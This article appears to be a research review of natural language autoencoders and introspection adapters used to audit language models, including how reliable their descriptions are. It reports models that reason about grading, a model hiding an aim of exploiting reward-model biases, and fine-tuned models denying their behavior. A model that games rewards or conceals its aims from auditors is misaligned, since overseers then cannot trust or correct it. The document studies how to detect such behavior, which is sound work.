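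Anthropic uses autoencoders to examine models before release. Bazzani and Mossing report that, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, autoencoders helped researchers find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about how someone would grade its work, although neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading. An auditing agent with an autoencoder also identified the hidden aim of a model that exploited a reward model's biases. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter had never revealed this aim in their version of the model.

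### A text can fit the activity and still be false

Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows that a text identifies a state, but not that its description of the state is true. In their example, the verbalizer writes that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim might be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector, so the second could be false without reducing the score.

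The same thing could happen with addition. Suppose the verbalizer describes Claude's activity during 36 + 59 as "adding two numbers, carrying the 1". The reconstructor could learn to associate "carrying the 1" with the activity that occurs during sums. The phrase would then help it reproduce the vector, even though Claude doesn't carry the 1.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how well one publicly available autoencoder distinguishes true claims from false ones. Denamganaï gave the autoencoder's reconstructor two texts and checked which one produced a vector closer to the model's actual activity. The autoencoder's own text produced the closer vector in all 320 comparisons with texts about other conversations.

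Denamganaï then had another model alter one, two or four claims in each text, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original text beat the altered versions only 56 to 64 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. With a single false claim, the figure was 60.2 percent across 35 conversations, and the margin of error included 50 percent.

The reason is that light rewording affected the reconstruction more than a false claim did. Adding a single false claim while keeping nearly the same words increased the reconstruction's error, measured as the angle between vectors, by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

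This shows that the score hardly penalizes a wrong detail, so training does little to make the verbalizer get details right. It doesn't show that 40 percent of the autoencoder's claims are false. Denamganaï also had to assume that the original texts were true. If some already contained errors, a few comparisons were between two false texts, which would bring the result closer to 50 percent. The altered claims were all about the conversation, which a reader could check. Nobody knows whether the autoencoder does better or worse on claims about what the model is planning.

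Anthropic's researchers report that the texts their autoencoders produce contain invented details, and that further training doesn't make these less frequent. According to Munigety's summary, they found that general themes are more often right than specific details, and that claims that recur across neighboring words are more reliable than claims that appear once. The researchers advise users to treat the texts as hypotheses and test them in other ways.

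One such test succeeded when Claude was writing a couplet. The autoencoder's text indicated that Claude planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference to Claude's activity. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This is good evidence that the state influenced the rhyme, and it doesn't rely on the reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld object that the advice is hardest to follow for a model's hidden motives, where people most want to use the tool, because nobody has an independent record of them.

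Rewarding accuracy directly seems to help. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that another model could verify against the text and a penalty for claims it could disprove. A short period of this training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but when they used it throughout training, the verbalizer learned to write vague, hedged texts.

Longer training on reconstruction could also make the texts less useful. In one test, a model answered math problems without writing any steps, and the researchers checked whether the autoencoder's text mentioned a plausible technique. Performance on this check improved early in training and then declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. Passing the check would also be weak evidence that a text describes how Claude does addition, because a text that mentioned carrying would count as plausible.

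### Whose explanation is it?

Goel and colleagues argue that any report of what fine-tuning changed must draw on privileged knowledge, because the information isn't in the prompt. But whether access is privileged depends on what the observer can do. In their experiment, an outside model that could ask a fine-tuned model 20 ordinary questions with the secret code attached did about as well as the adapter, whose advantage was that it didn't need the code.

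A report can still be a model's own if the model was trained to give it. A doctor could teach patients with known injuries to describe their pain as stabbing or burning, and a new patient who learned these words would still be reporting their own pain, because the report would change if the pain did. The introspection adapters pass a basic version of this test, since the same adapter and question produce different answers from different fine-tuned models. It's less clear that the answers depend on the part of the model that produces the behavior.

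Unlike a patient, who keeps the ability to describe pain after learning it, a model can describe itself this way only while the adapter is attached. Without it, the AuditBench models go back to denying their behavior. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their method, which trains one copy of a model to explain another copy that stays fixed. Training changes the explaining copy, so strictly speaking it describes the model as it was before training.

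With a natural language autoencoder, the model under study processes its text as usual, and a separate copy with different weights describes its activity. The description is therefore not the model's own explanation. The copy helps because it starts out representing things in the same way as the original. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this similarity accounts for most of a model's advantage in explaining itself.

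These methods therefore make a model easier to interpret without giving it much more insight into itself. That may be enough for someone checking a model for hidden behavior, since a warning is equally useful whether it comes from the model or from a tool built from a copy of it.
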